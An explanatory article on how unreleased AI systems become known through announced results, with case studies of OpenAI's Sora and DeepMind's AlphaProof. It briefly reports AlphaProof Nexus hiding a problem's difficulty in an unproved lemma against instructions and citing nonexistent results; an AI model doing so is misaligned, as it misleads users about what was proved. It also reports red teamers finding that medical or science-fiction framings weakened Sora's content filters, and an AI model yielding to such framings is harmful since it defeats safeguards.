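# Unreleased AI systems revealed by announced results and competition scores

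## How an AI system can be known before it is available

AI companies often publish what a system can do well before anyone outside can use it. In July 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that the company did not plan to release anything that good "for many months", as quoted in a comment on Redwood Research's blog. OpenAI's next product, GPT-5, was due soon, but Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* pointed out that buyers should not expect it to have the olympiad capability.

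An *announced result* is a score, a proof, a video or any other output that a developer publishes from a system the public cannot yet use. Eight cases, from OpenAI's Sora videos of February 2024 to the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, are worth close study because outsiders have little else to go on. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern the systems they use themselves, notes that the public learns what a system can do at about the time the company releases it. It is unclear from outside whether companies assess their internal systems in the same way as the ones they release.

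### From training to general release

Developers begin training a large language model with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text across a very large body of data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), attributes the intelligence of modern systems mostly to pretraining and treats the many techniques around it as ways to harness the result. One of those techniques is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

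It is hard to say exactly when a model is finished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's abilities and risks, mentions "snapshots" from various points in training and a separate "helpful only" version without safeguards. A developer can test any of these, so an announced result may come from a version that never becomes a product.

Internal use comes next, when staff start to rely on the model for coding, research or building further models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* uses similar stages, with sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale once deployment is external. External deployment includes both *restricted access*, when only testers or partners chosen by the developer can use the system, and *general release*,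 when any member of the public can use it, free or paid.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held a 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview, opened an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026, and published the system card on 7 April. By then it had decided against general release and had offered access, for cybersecurity work only, to a number of organisations that maintain important software. The scores were therefore published six weeks after staff began using the model. The olympiad result seems to have come out at an earlier stage. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that people at such companies usually know the state of the art months before anyone else, but that this result was brand new and had surprised many of his colleagues.

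A model can be at two of the stages at once, with general release for some tasks and restricted access for others. In a later system card, Anthropic describes one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is for a small number of trusted partners.

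*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, allows for AI systems that a company only ever uses internally. A participant in the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large model, keep it internal, and sell cheaper models distilled from it (smaller models trained to reproduce its outputs). The public would then get a different model from the one that produced the announced result, and how much of the original's ability it retained would have to be measured.

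### What a score belongs to

A score reported for a model, such as 88%, also depends on *test-time compute* and the *scaffold*. Test-time compute is the computation used while the model works on a problem, as opposed to the computation used to train it. The scaffold is software around the model that runs it many times, gives it tools, or checks and selects its answers.

Test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, has grown greatly. Brown said that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, worked on a question for seconds, the company's Deep Research product for minutes, and the olympiad model for hours. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want companies to report how they split test-time compute between internal and public models, because enough of it can make a model far more capable than its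 training alone would suggest.

The simplest way to spend it is to try again. Suppose a model solves some problem in 10% of independent tries. A single try fails with probability 0.9, and twenty tries all fail with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12. So the chance that at least one of the twenty succeeds is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

With 44 tries it reaches 99%. The model is the same throughout; the developer has simply bought 44 times as much computation.

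Measurements show the same effect. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the MATH collection of mathematics problems and measured its *coverage*, the share of problems it solved at least once. Coverage was 82.9% with 100 tries and 98.44% with 10,000. If all the problems had been equally hard for the model, the formula above would have predicted the second figure after roughly 240 tries. It took far more because the problems vary in difficulty. The model solves the easy ones early, and its chance of solving the remaining ones on any given try is so small that each further gain takes several times as many tries as the last.

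Repeated sampling helps only if someone or something can recognise a correct answer. If a model is right 10% of the time, twenty tries produce on average two right answers and eighteen wrong ones, and a person who picks among them blindly is still right 10% of the time. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a small theorem to this effect. Suppose exactly one of a set of possible actions is bad, and a model proposes all of them equally often whichever one is bad. Counting even a million proposals then reveals nothing about which action to avoid. More sampling makes it more likely that a good answer is among the tries, but identifying it takes information from another source.

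An imperfect checker supplies only some of that information. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a model that is right in 10% of tries makes 1,000 tries, 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones pass, so an answer that passes is right about 69% of the time. On a harder problem, where the model is right in 1% of tries, 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones pass, and the figure drops to 17%. More tries increase both numbers in proportion, so the percentages stay the same. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes the general point that extra computation cannot separate false passes from true ones. The exception it names is a checker that never passes a wrong answer, such as a program that verifies formal proofs.

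A public product that scores 10% and an announced result of 88% can come from the same trained model, if the product gets one try per problem and the announced result used twenty tries and a reliable checker. In that case, the public is behind in budget and software, and an outsider with money could close most of the gap. If the announced score came from a single try by a newly trained model, an outsider might not be able to reproduce it, however much they spent on repeated tries. Readers can't tell from the score alone which case applies. Repeated tries are likely to inflate scores most in mathematics and programming, where answers are easiest to check.

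### The hidden frontier and two ways to time it

The *hidden frontier* is the set of capabilities that exist inside AI developers but in no generally released system. A list of secret models would describe it poorly. Charnock and colleagues deliberately count a model as "internally deployed" if staff use it for sensitive work such as AI research, even when customers can use it too. Such a model adds to the hidden frontier only if staff get something out of it that customers can't, for instance by running it for longer or with its safeguards off.

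Estimates of how far unreleased systems are ahead of public ones are uncertain. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the Redwood Research blog, Buck guesses that working inside an AI company is about as useful to a well-connected safety researcher as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He says he is unsure of the figure, which covers all useful information and not only model capabilities. He thinks the number is small because companies have little private information that bears on safety. He also doubts that staff now learn about model capabilities much sooner than outsiders do, since competition pushes companies to release models soon after training and evaluation. He adds that a company confident of a solid lead would feel less of this pressure and might hold back its best systems.

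By November 2026 companies were holding systems back, apparently for a different reason. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones and reported a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources said they were worried about controlling the models. Anonymous impressions can't show how large the gap is, and people alarmed enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical of the staff. But their accounts make it hard to keep assuming that competition alone keeps the gap short.

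The law adds little to what outsiders know about unreleased systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a model has been and will be used. Neither specifies what information about internal deployments developers should disclose or make public. Outsiders mostly see what companies choose to show, and companies have reason to show their successes.

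An announced result has a date, and we can measure two intervals from it. The *release interval* is the time until the same developer makes that system, or its stated successor, generally available. The *matching interval* is the time until the public can use any developer's system that does as well on the same task.

The release interval and the matching interval can differ widely. If a company announces a score in January and releases the system in November, while a competitor releases an equally good one in April, the release interval is ten months and the matching interval is three. The company's lead over publicly available systems lasted only those three months. If the company instead releases a cheaper version in March under the same name, with less test-time compute and a score below January's, the release interval is two months and the matching interval has not yet ended. If a developer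 never releases the system or a successor, there is no release interval, though the matching interval may still end.

The matching interval depends on what counts as "the same task". For example, the release of Fable 5 could end the interval for a mathematical result from its underlying model, but not for a result in offensive cybersecurity, because Fable 5's safeguards block that work.

Both intervals also leave out whatever happened before the announcement. Buck gives the examples of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished pretraining about seven months before release, and o1, which by his estimate stayed secret for ten months. Neither interval would include those months if the announcement came on release day. For Mythos Preview, they leave out six weeks of internal use. A system's lead over the public, measured from the announcement, is therefore a lower bound on how long the capability was hidden.

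*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies can use their strongest systems internally to develop the next ones, and so influence what the public gets and when. The length of the wait before release may depend in part on the unreleased system itself.

### Who checked the result

The weakest support for an announced result is the developer's word. The result may still be true, but even a careful company that publishes a lot of detail ran the test itself, chose what to report and benefits from the outcome.

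An announced result is more credible when graders have scored it, even if the developer chose them. OpenAI used three former medallists to grade its olympiad solutions, and they had to agree on each score. The graders were qualified, and the company posted the proofs for outsiders to read. Still, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) correctly reported at the time that nobody had independently confirmed the result.

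An independent body sets or holds the test and reaches its own verdict, as a contest's organisers or a government institute might. Independence is a matter of degree, because nobody can test an unreleased system unless its developer gives them access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, and used their findings in its own risk assessment. OpenAI went further on access in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and that Apollo can access some models that are not yet public. These evaluators examine alignment and safeguards, so their reports may not check a headline capability score. It also matters whether an evaluator can publish an unwelcome finding.

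A machine-checked proof requires the least trust of all. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and a proof that passes is correct regardless of who or what wrote it. People must still check that the formal statement means what the announcement claims. Lean's check establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed first, how much computation they used, or how far a mathematician steered the work. An independent examiner who runs the system under known conditions can learn more about it from even a modest test score than from the proof.

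Each of the eight cases therefore raises the same questions. What exactly did the developer show? Who checked it, and at which of these levels? What system produced it, with what scaffold and how much computation? When could the public produce the same result?

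## Sora: videos in February 2024, a product in December 2024

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI published videos of up to a minute made by Sora, a model that generates video from a written description. Almost nobody outside the company could use the model. In its announcement, *Sora*, OpenAI said it was showing the work early to get feedback from outsiders and to give the public a sense of what was coming. It published no test or score with the videos, so viewers judged them by eye.

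OpenAI said on the same page that Sora had generated every video there directly, without modification. That would rule out retouching, but the company could still have picked the clips from a much larger number. Even so, some had visible faults. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* noted at the time that in a clip of two pirate ships fighting in a cup, the cup's rim rises out of the waves after the camera moves.

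According to Wikipedia's *Sora (text-to-video model)*, Altman also posted Sora videos in reply to prompts from Twitter users. These videos are somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI hadn't written the prompts and had little time to look for ones that suited the model. But Altman still chose which requests to answer, and he could have made several attempts at each.

### How Sora makes a video

*Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), OpenAI's technical report from the same day, outlines the method but omits details of the model and its implementation.

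The first step is compression. A minute of video at 1920 × 1080 pixels and 24 frames a second contains about 3 billion pixels, far too many for a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to handle one by one. OpenAI trained a network that shrinks a video in both space and time into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent representation. Sora works only on this compressed form, and a second network, the decoder, turns it back into pixels.

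OpenAI then cuts the compressed video into *spacetime patches*, each covering a small area of the picture for a short stretch of time. Sora uses patches as a language model uses tokens (short pieces of text). A video of any shape or length can be turned into a sequence of patches, and a still image is treated as a video with one frame, so OpenAI could train Sora on both at their original size. Earlier developers typically cropped or trimmed videos to one format, such as four-second clips at 256 × 256 pixels. For comparison, OpenAI trained a version of its model on videos cropped to squares, and that version sometimes generated videos with the subject partly out of the frame.

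During training, the transformer receives patches with random noise mixed in, along with a text caption, and learns to predict the clean patches. To make a video, Sora starts from a grid of pure noise, whose dimensions set the size of the result, and removes the noise over many steps, guided by the user's text. The decoder then produces the pixels. Sora can generate a whole clip at once this way, and OpenAI says that processing many frames together keeps a person or object the same after it briefly leaves the picture. In the technical report, however, OpenAI claims only that this often works.

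A model can't learn to follow detailed instructions from videos with poor descriptions, so OpenAI trained a separate model to write detailed captions for all the training videos. It also used GPT, its language model, to expand a user's short prompt into a long one before passing it to Sora. Because of this simple scaffold, the quality of a clip depends partly on GPT.

To support its claim that the method improves with scale, OpenAI showed samples side by side from increasing amounts of training computation. Factorial Funds' *Under The Hood* gives the amounts as a base level, 4 times the base and 32 times the base. The prompts and starting noise were the same throughout, which removes one source of luck from the comparison, and OpenAI reported a marked improvement in quality. But the company chose which samples to show, gave no numerical measure of quality and didn't disclose the base amount.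 The samples are decent evidence that more training helped, but they don't show how much better the model would get with another 32-fold increase, or how much training someone would have to pay for before the public could use it.

### What a chosen clip can establish

In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that Sora could simulate simple actions that change the world, such as a man eating a burger and leaving bite marks. On the announcement page, published the same day, OpenAI warned that a person might bite a cookie and leave no mark. Both statements can be true because Sora produces a different video each time, and only some of them show the bite correctly. A chosen clip shows that the model can do something at least once, but not how often it does so, which is what a paying user would care about most.

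Suppose one model produces a good clip once in every 2 attempts and another once in every 100. To fill a web page with ten good clips, a developer needs about 20 attempts from the first model and about 1,000 from the second. The two pages could look equally impressive. To tell the models apart, a reader would need to know how many clips the developer threw away, and OpenAI didn't give that number for Sora.

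Choosing a clip is also quick, since a person can usually see within seconds whether a short clip is any good. The best of *n* random clips is, on average, better than a share *n*/(*n* + 1) of everything the model produces. If someone makes 99 clips and shows only the best, that clip will on average beat 99% of the model's output. The gap between that clip and a typical one is larger when the model is more erratic.

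The best account of how much Sora footage was discarded comes from Shy Kids, a three-person Toronto team with early access from OpenAI. They used Sora to make "Air Head", a short film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. In fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024), Patrick Cederberg, who handled post-production, said they made "hundreds of generations" of 10 to 20 seconds each for about a minute and a half of finished footage. He guessed that the ratio of raw to final footage was 300 to 1, but warned that his maths was bad.

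The two figures are inconsistent. Ninety seconds at 300 to 1 would be 27,000 seconds of raw video, or between 1,350 and 2,700 clips. If "hundreds" means 500 clips averaging 15 seconds, the ratio is about 83 to 1. DW's *Air Head* also mentions hundreds of prompts, so the lower ratio seems more likely, though even at that ratio the audience saw little more than 1% of the footage.

Much of the discarded footage had basic errors, such as a balloon that wasn't yellow or had a face on it. The same prompt gave different results each time, so the team had to describe the character's clothes and balloon at length to keep them roughly alike from shot to shot. Cederberg estimated that a request for a camera pan worked about six times in ten. If a shot needed a pan, the right balloon and the right clothes, and each independently came out correctly 60% of the time, about 22% of attempts would get all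 three. Twenty attempts would yield at least one success more than 99% of the time. In No Film School's *How Good is Sora Actually?*, the makers mention a big collection of "horrifying visuals" left over from the project.

The team generated clips at a low resolution (480p) to save time, then enlarged the clips they kept with other software. They also removed unwanted faces and strings from the balloon, recoloured it, corrected clips that looked like slow motion, and added film grain. One shot pans up from the character's jeans to the balloon. Sora didn't produce that movement, so they generated a tall image and moved a crop across it.

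OpenAI disclosed in *Sora first impressions*, its showcase of the film, that the artists had edited the videos. Film-makers routinely discard most of what they shoot, and three people finishing such a film in under two weeks is an achievement for the tool. But "Air Head" shows what Sora could do with skilled editors and hundreds of attempts, which is much more than someone could expect from typing a single prompt.

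### Restricted access and the leak

On the day it announced Sora, OpenAI gave access to red teamers, specialists who attack a system to find its risks, and to some visual artists, designers and film-makers. The group of artists was small at first; a former talent agent recalled that seven film-makers had early access, according to TheWrap's *Collage Wants to Navigate New AI Studios Through the Hollywood System*. By December more than 300 users in over 60 countries had made more than 500,000 requests, or roughly 1,700 each, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). Even if only one request in a thousand had produced a striking clip, OpenAI would have had 500 to show.

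Red teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations between September and December, after earlier work on a version without the product's safeguards. They found, for example, that prompts with medical or science-fiction settings weakened the filters against sexual content. They also commented on the model's general performance, but OpenAI published no measurements of video quality from their work. By then outsiders had used Sora extensively, but the public still had no independent estimate of how often it worked.

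On 26 November 2024 a group of the artists used Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to give the public access to Sora. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, reported that they had published access to its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model. The model stayed on OpenAI's computers, so the company was able to end the leak by cutting off access. The tool was online for around three hours, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI Sora leaked in protest of art washing*. One user found that it could make ten-second clips at up to 1080p and thought it looked like an optimised version of Sora.

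The artists objected to unpaid work. In an open letter, they told OpenAI that they were not its "free bug testers" or "PR puppets". Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024) reports that more than 600 people signed it. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that the artists' feedback had shaped its features and safeguards. The group also claimed that OpenAI controlled and approved all outputs from the programme. The spokesperson's reply, as Goldman quotes it, didn't address this. If the claim is right, the artist and then OpenAI selected clips from the early-access programme before the public saw them. OpenAI didn't select the clips from the leak, though the people who posted them probably picked their favourites too.

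### The release of Sora Turbo

OpenAI made Sora generally available on 9 December 2024, 298 days after announcing it. The company released a new version, Sora Turbo, instead of the February model, and described it in *Sora is here* (2024) as significantly faster. Clips could be up to 20 seconds long, a third of the length OpenAI had advertised in February. The company acknowledged that this version had "many limitations", including unrealistic physics and trouble with complex actions over long durations.

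Only adults with a paid ChatGPT Plus or Pro subscription could use it, and people in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area had to wait. OpenAI closed new sign-ups by the next day because of heavy demand and had reopened them by 16 December, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Sora*. The 298-day interval therefore measures the wait, in most countries, for a stated successor that made shorter clips. The December release still couldn't make a minute-long clip in one piece.

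A Plus subscriber could make up to 50 videos a month at 480p, the resolution Shy Kids had used. At that rate, making 500 clips for a film like "Air Head" would have taken ten months. The Pro plan offered ten times as much, enough to make them in one month. Subscribers got a model related to the one in the demonstrations, but those on the Plus plan had far fewer chances to find a good clip.

OpenAI never said how much of the ten months went on safety and how much on cost. It spent some of the time on filters, watermarks and red teaming. Speed was clearly a problem too. In April a clip took Cederberg about 10 to 20 minutes, depending on the time of day and demand, while OpenAI's system card describes video generation as taking "a few seconds". These figures don't measure the same job, so their ratio means little, but they suggest that the February model was too slow to offer to millions of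 people. OpenAI also said in December that it was still working to make the technology affordable for everyone. The ten-month gap probably reflects the time needed to turn a demonstration into a product more than a decision by OpenAI to hold back a finished one.

### The rival generators

Kling, Luma Dream Machine and Runway Gen-3 gave the public good AI video from the summer of 2024, before Sora's release in December. If any of them was as good as the February version of Sora, the public waited only about four to six months for a model of that quality.

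It's hard to say whether any of these rivals matched Sora, because there was no score to compare and the answer depends on which property of the videos someone picks. In April, before those rivals arrived, fxguide judged the clips from Runway's existing product inferior to Sora's in quality and length, but thought Runway perhaps had the most advanced controls for camera movement. A film-maker who cared mostly about control might already have preferred the public tool. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that in November the artists behind the leak recommended four open-source generators (CogVideoX, Mochi 1, LTX Video and Pyramid Flow). The artists were in a dispute with OpenAI and had reason to promote alternatives, but they conceded that such tools often require technical skills that many artists lack.

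A fair comparison would have given each system the same prompts and published every first attempt. Only OpenAI and its chosen testers could have run the February model this way. It is therefore uncertain how long rivals took to match Sora, but the dates of these three systems suggest at least about four months.

### What became of Sora

OpenAI announced and launched Sora 2, which added synchronised speech and sound effects, on the same day, 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) described the February 2024 model as the "GPT‑1 moment for video", comparing it to the first and weakest of the company's GPT language models.

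The new app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January 2026 downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). On 24 March OpenAI said it would shut Sora down. This also ended a deal for Disney to invest $1 billion and license more than 200 characters, before any money had changed hands.

Cost seems to have been a large part of the reason OpenAI shut Sora down. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on users' videos. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) cites industry sources who said the product had fallen behind competing models. According to a spokesperson in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, the Sora research team moved on to simulating the physical world for robotics.

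OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for the API, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. In October The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating to give Sora to a startup that makes video tools for film-makers. The startup's founders include Bill Peebles, who had led the Sora research, and the former Disney executive Jeffrey Katzenberg. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relays that the startup would be able to customise the model substantially, though it was unclear whether OpenAI would hand over the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI might take a stake in the startup in return, according to Infobae's *Hollywood sería el próximo destino de Sora* (2026), but the companies had announced no agreement by mid-October.

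## AlphaProof: a silver-medal score in July 2024, the method in November 2025

On 25 July 2024, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two systems the public couldn't use, had together solved four of the six problems at that month's olympiad. Each problem was worth seven points, and all four solutions earned full marks, for a score of 28 out of 42. A gold medal required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 human contestants reached.

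The system missed gold by one point, but it needed another complete solution to get there. A contestant can earn a point or two for partial progress, while AlphaProof produces either a finished proof or nothing, so in practice its score rises in steps of seven. For gold it needed to solve one of the two combinatorics problems, and it solved neither. It did solve the hardest problem in the competition, which only five contestants solved.

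Outsiders could judge this result more easily than the Sora videos because DeepMind had two mathematicians mark the solutions by the official rules. They were Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's later paper in Nature, reports that the team stopped training and fixed all settings before the problems came out, and that Lean had checked AlphaProof's three proofs before the judges marked them. Outsiders have only the company's account of how the system found the proofs.

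DeepMind's systems also had two advantages over the contestants. Contestants work in two sessions of 4.5 hours, whereas AlphaProof took two to three days for each of the three problems it solved, although AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. People also translated the problems into formal language first. The judges had told DeepMind that they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal statements. In a side experiment, DeepMind's translation software correctly formalised the three problems that AlphaProof solved, so human translation probably didn't decide the result. Formalising the problems was still hard, and experts failed to state one of the combinatorics problems in Lean on the first day.

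### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

Someone writing a proof in Lean sees a list of established facts and remaining goals. They enter a command, called a *tactic*, and Lean either rejects it or updates the list. One tactic splits the goal "P and Q" into two goals, P and Q. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

AlphaProof treats this as a one-player game. It is modeled on AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The current list is the position and a tactic is a move. AlphaProof loses one point per move, which rewards short proofs. When a goal splits, only the longest branch counts. If one split leaves parts that need 3 and 5 tactics and another leaves parts that need 4 each, both total 8, but the first counts as 5 and the second as 4. AlphaProof therefore learns to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

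A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the position and produces a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain. A search program uses both to explore possible proofs. At each position *s* it follows the tactic *a* with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1),

where the sum runs over all tactics *b* tried at that position. Q estimates how close the tactic is to a finished proof. It equals γ^(steps left − 1), where γ is a discount factor below 1, so a tactic that finishes the goal at once gets the maximum value of 1. π is the network's initial rating of the tactic, N counts how often the search has tried it, and c and τ control how widely the search explores.

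For example, suppose c and τ are both 1 and the search has tried tactics at some position 100 times. The network rated one tactic 0.6, and the search has tried it 80 times, so its second term is 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.07. Another tactic has a rating of 0.1 and 4 tries, so its second term is 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.2. The search therefore picks the second tactic unless the first one's Q is at least 0.13 higher. This lets the search try a poorly rated tactic when the highly rated one isn't leading to a proof.

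DeepMind adapted the search to mathematics in two ways. When a goal splits into parts, the system has to prove all of them, so the search starts with the part that looks hardest. Unlike chess, mathematics has no fixed list of legal moves, so the search samples more tactics from the network at positions it visits often.

### Training on 80 million statements

AlphaProof needed a large supply of different problems to learn from, whereas AlphaZero could learn from endless games that all began from the same position. People had written far too few problems in Lean, so DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's general language models, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. Experts supplied about 2,500 translations to start with. The model then translated problems that already had a correct Lean version, and the team kept the translations that a low-compute version of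 AlphaProof could prove equivalent to that version. This process eventually yielded about 70,000 training examples for the translator.

The translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 representative olympiad problems, its first attempt was correct 60% of the time, and only 33% of the time in combinatorics. These errors did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

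The network had already trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. In the main phase, AlphaProof tried to either prove or disprove each translated statement, with the choice made at random. Lean checked the results, and the network trained on the successes. Scheduling software favoured problems that AlphaProof solved on only some attempts, and allowed longer searches after repeated failures.

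Hubert and colleagues put this phase at about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU days, more than training on them. The researchers think training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

### Learning on the test problem

The trained system could not solve the hardest olympiad problems just by searching for longer. For these, DeepMind used *test-time reinforcement learning*, in which AlphaProof keeps training while it works on a single problem. A Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of the network then practises on the variants and the original, as in the main training, until it proves the original.

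Unlike repeated sampling, this changes the model itself. The network that proved the hardest 2024 problem was a version trained specifically for it. A user with only the general AlphaProof network and an ordinary search would not have had the silver-medal system.

The scaffold had another part for problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions with this property". The publicly available Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 answers to each problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each answer. This eliminated 99% of the wrong answers on one problem and 98% on another, but only 7% on the hardest.

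### What the scores cost

The Nature paper reports results on three sets of problems that DeepMind had kept out of training: miniF2F-test, from high-school competitions; formal-imo, 258 non-geometry problems from past olympiads; and PutnamBench-test, 189 problems from an undergraduate competition. It gives computation in TPU time, which we can convert roughly into money using a later DeepMind paper. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of 27.5 hours on the same type of chip at $60, or about $2.18 an hour.

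| Average computation per problem | Approximate cost | miniF2F-test | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | $0.07 | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | $26 | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning, 50 TPU days | $2,600 | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning, 500 TPU days | $26,000 | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

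The largest search budget used 129,000 TPU days across all 258 olympiad problems, more than the main training run. At the same rate, that would cost nearly $7 million. It solved about 38 more problems than a 12-hour search, at a cost of roughly $180,000 per extra problem.

At its cheapest setting, about seven cents a problem, AlphaProof beat DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the strongest rival that Hubert and colleagues list. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 88.9% on miniF2F and 5.3% on the undergraduate problems, though the miniF2F comparison is approximate because versions of the benchmark differ. So the cost of running AlphaProof can't be the whole reason DeepMind didn't sell it. A limited market for Lean proofs and the work of building a product may have mattered more, but the company hasn't explained its decision.

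Even with the largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems in formal-imo, against 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra. So its two failures at the 2024 olympiad were probably not bad luck. These benchmark results don't show how much compute the silver medal took. DeepMind reported how many days the olympiad solutions took but not how many chips it used, and the version of AlphaProof that competed used methods similar, but not necessarily identical, to those in the paper.

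### AlphaGeometry 2

DeepMind needed a second system because Lean's mathematical library lacked much of the geometry that olympiad problems use. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a program that uses fixed rules to deduce everything it can from a diagram. If the program can't reach the conclusion, the language model suggests an extra point or line, and the program tries again. For the 2024 problem, the model suggested one extra point, which created the pairs of similar triangles the proof needed.

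*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system solved 84% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, against 54% for its predecessor. AlphaGeometry2's formal language can express only 88% of those problems, so the system solved about 95% of the ones it could state. The other 12% involve such things as three-dimensional figures and inequalities.

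### Who could use AlphaProof

DeepMind published the Nature paper on 12 November 2025, 475 days after the announcement. Until then outsiders had the proofs and a short description of the method, but not enough detail to reproduce it. Scientific American's *Google’s AI Can Beat the Smartest High Schoolers in Math*, which covered the geometry results in February 2025, mentioned a $5 million prize for the first AI system to win olympiad gold. Only open-source systems were eligible, which ruled out DeepMind's.

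With the paper, DeepMind published pseudocode (an outline of the program in readable form) and benchmark problems, and promised an interactive tool. On the same day, one of the paper's authors opened a discussion about a "trusted tester programme", which offered restricted access that people had to register for. In the thread, *AlphaProof trusted tester programme (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), the mathematician Emily Riehl asked whether AlphaProof could translate definitions into Lean and whether it could use earlier results in a file to prove later ones. Sixteen months after the announcement, a leading user of such software still had to ask basic questions about using the system in research.

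Some mathematicians seem to have tried AlphaProof before then. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the paper, links to a companion article in Nature headed "Mathematicians put AI model AlphaProof to the test". More detail is available about what it was like to work with AlphaProof Nexus, a later framework in which a general Gemini model writes the proof and can call on AlphaProof for individual steps. Tsoukalas and colleagues say their mathematical collaborators learned something about a problem even from failed attempts. Because the attempts were in Lean, the mathematicians could go straight to the unproved steps without rechecking the rest.

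The same paper describes two common failures. Nexus often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into a single unproved lemma that restated the problem, even when instructed not to. It also relied on supposedly established results that did not exist. This account is useful, but it comes from DeepMind and its partners. Gergely Bérczi, the first research mathematician to use Nexus, is a co-author, and his employer, Aarhus University, describes him as an early tester of another DeepMind system for mathematicians.

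### Overtaken by general models

DeepMind also said in its 2024 announcement that it had tried the olympiad problems on another system, which was built on Gemini, reasoned in ordinary language and needed no translation into Lean. DeepMind gave no score for this system and said only that the results "showed great promise".

A year later that approach had overtaken AlphaProof. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the next olympiad, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts. Hubert and colleagues still wrote in November that the olympiad had so far been out of reach for current language models, a statement that was four months out of date when Nature printed it. By May 2026 many of the advances in AI mathematics were coming from general-purpose models with no special mathematical training, according to Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI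 is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*

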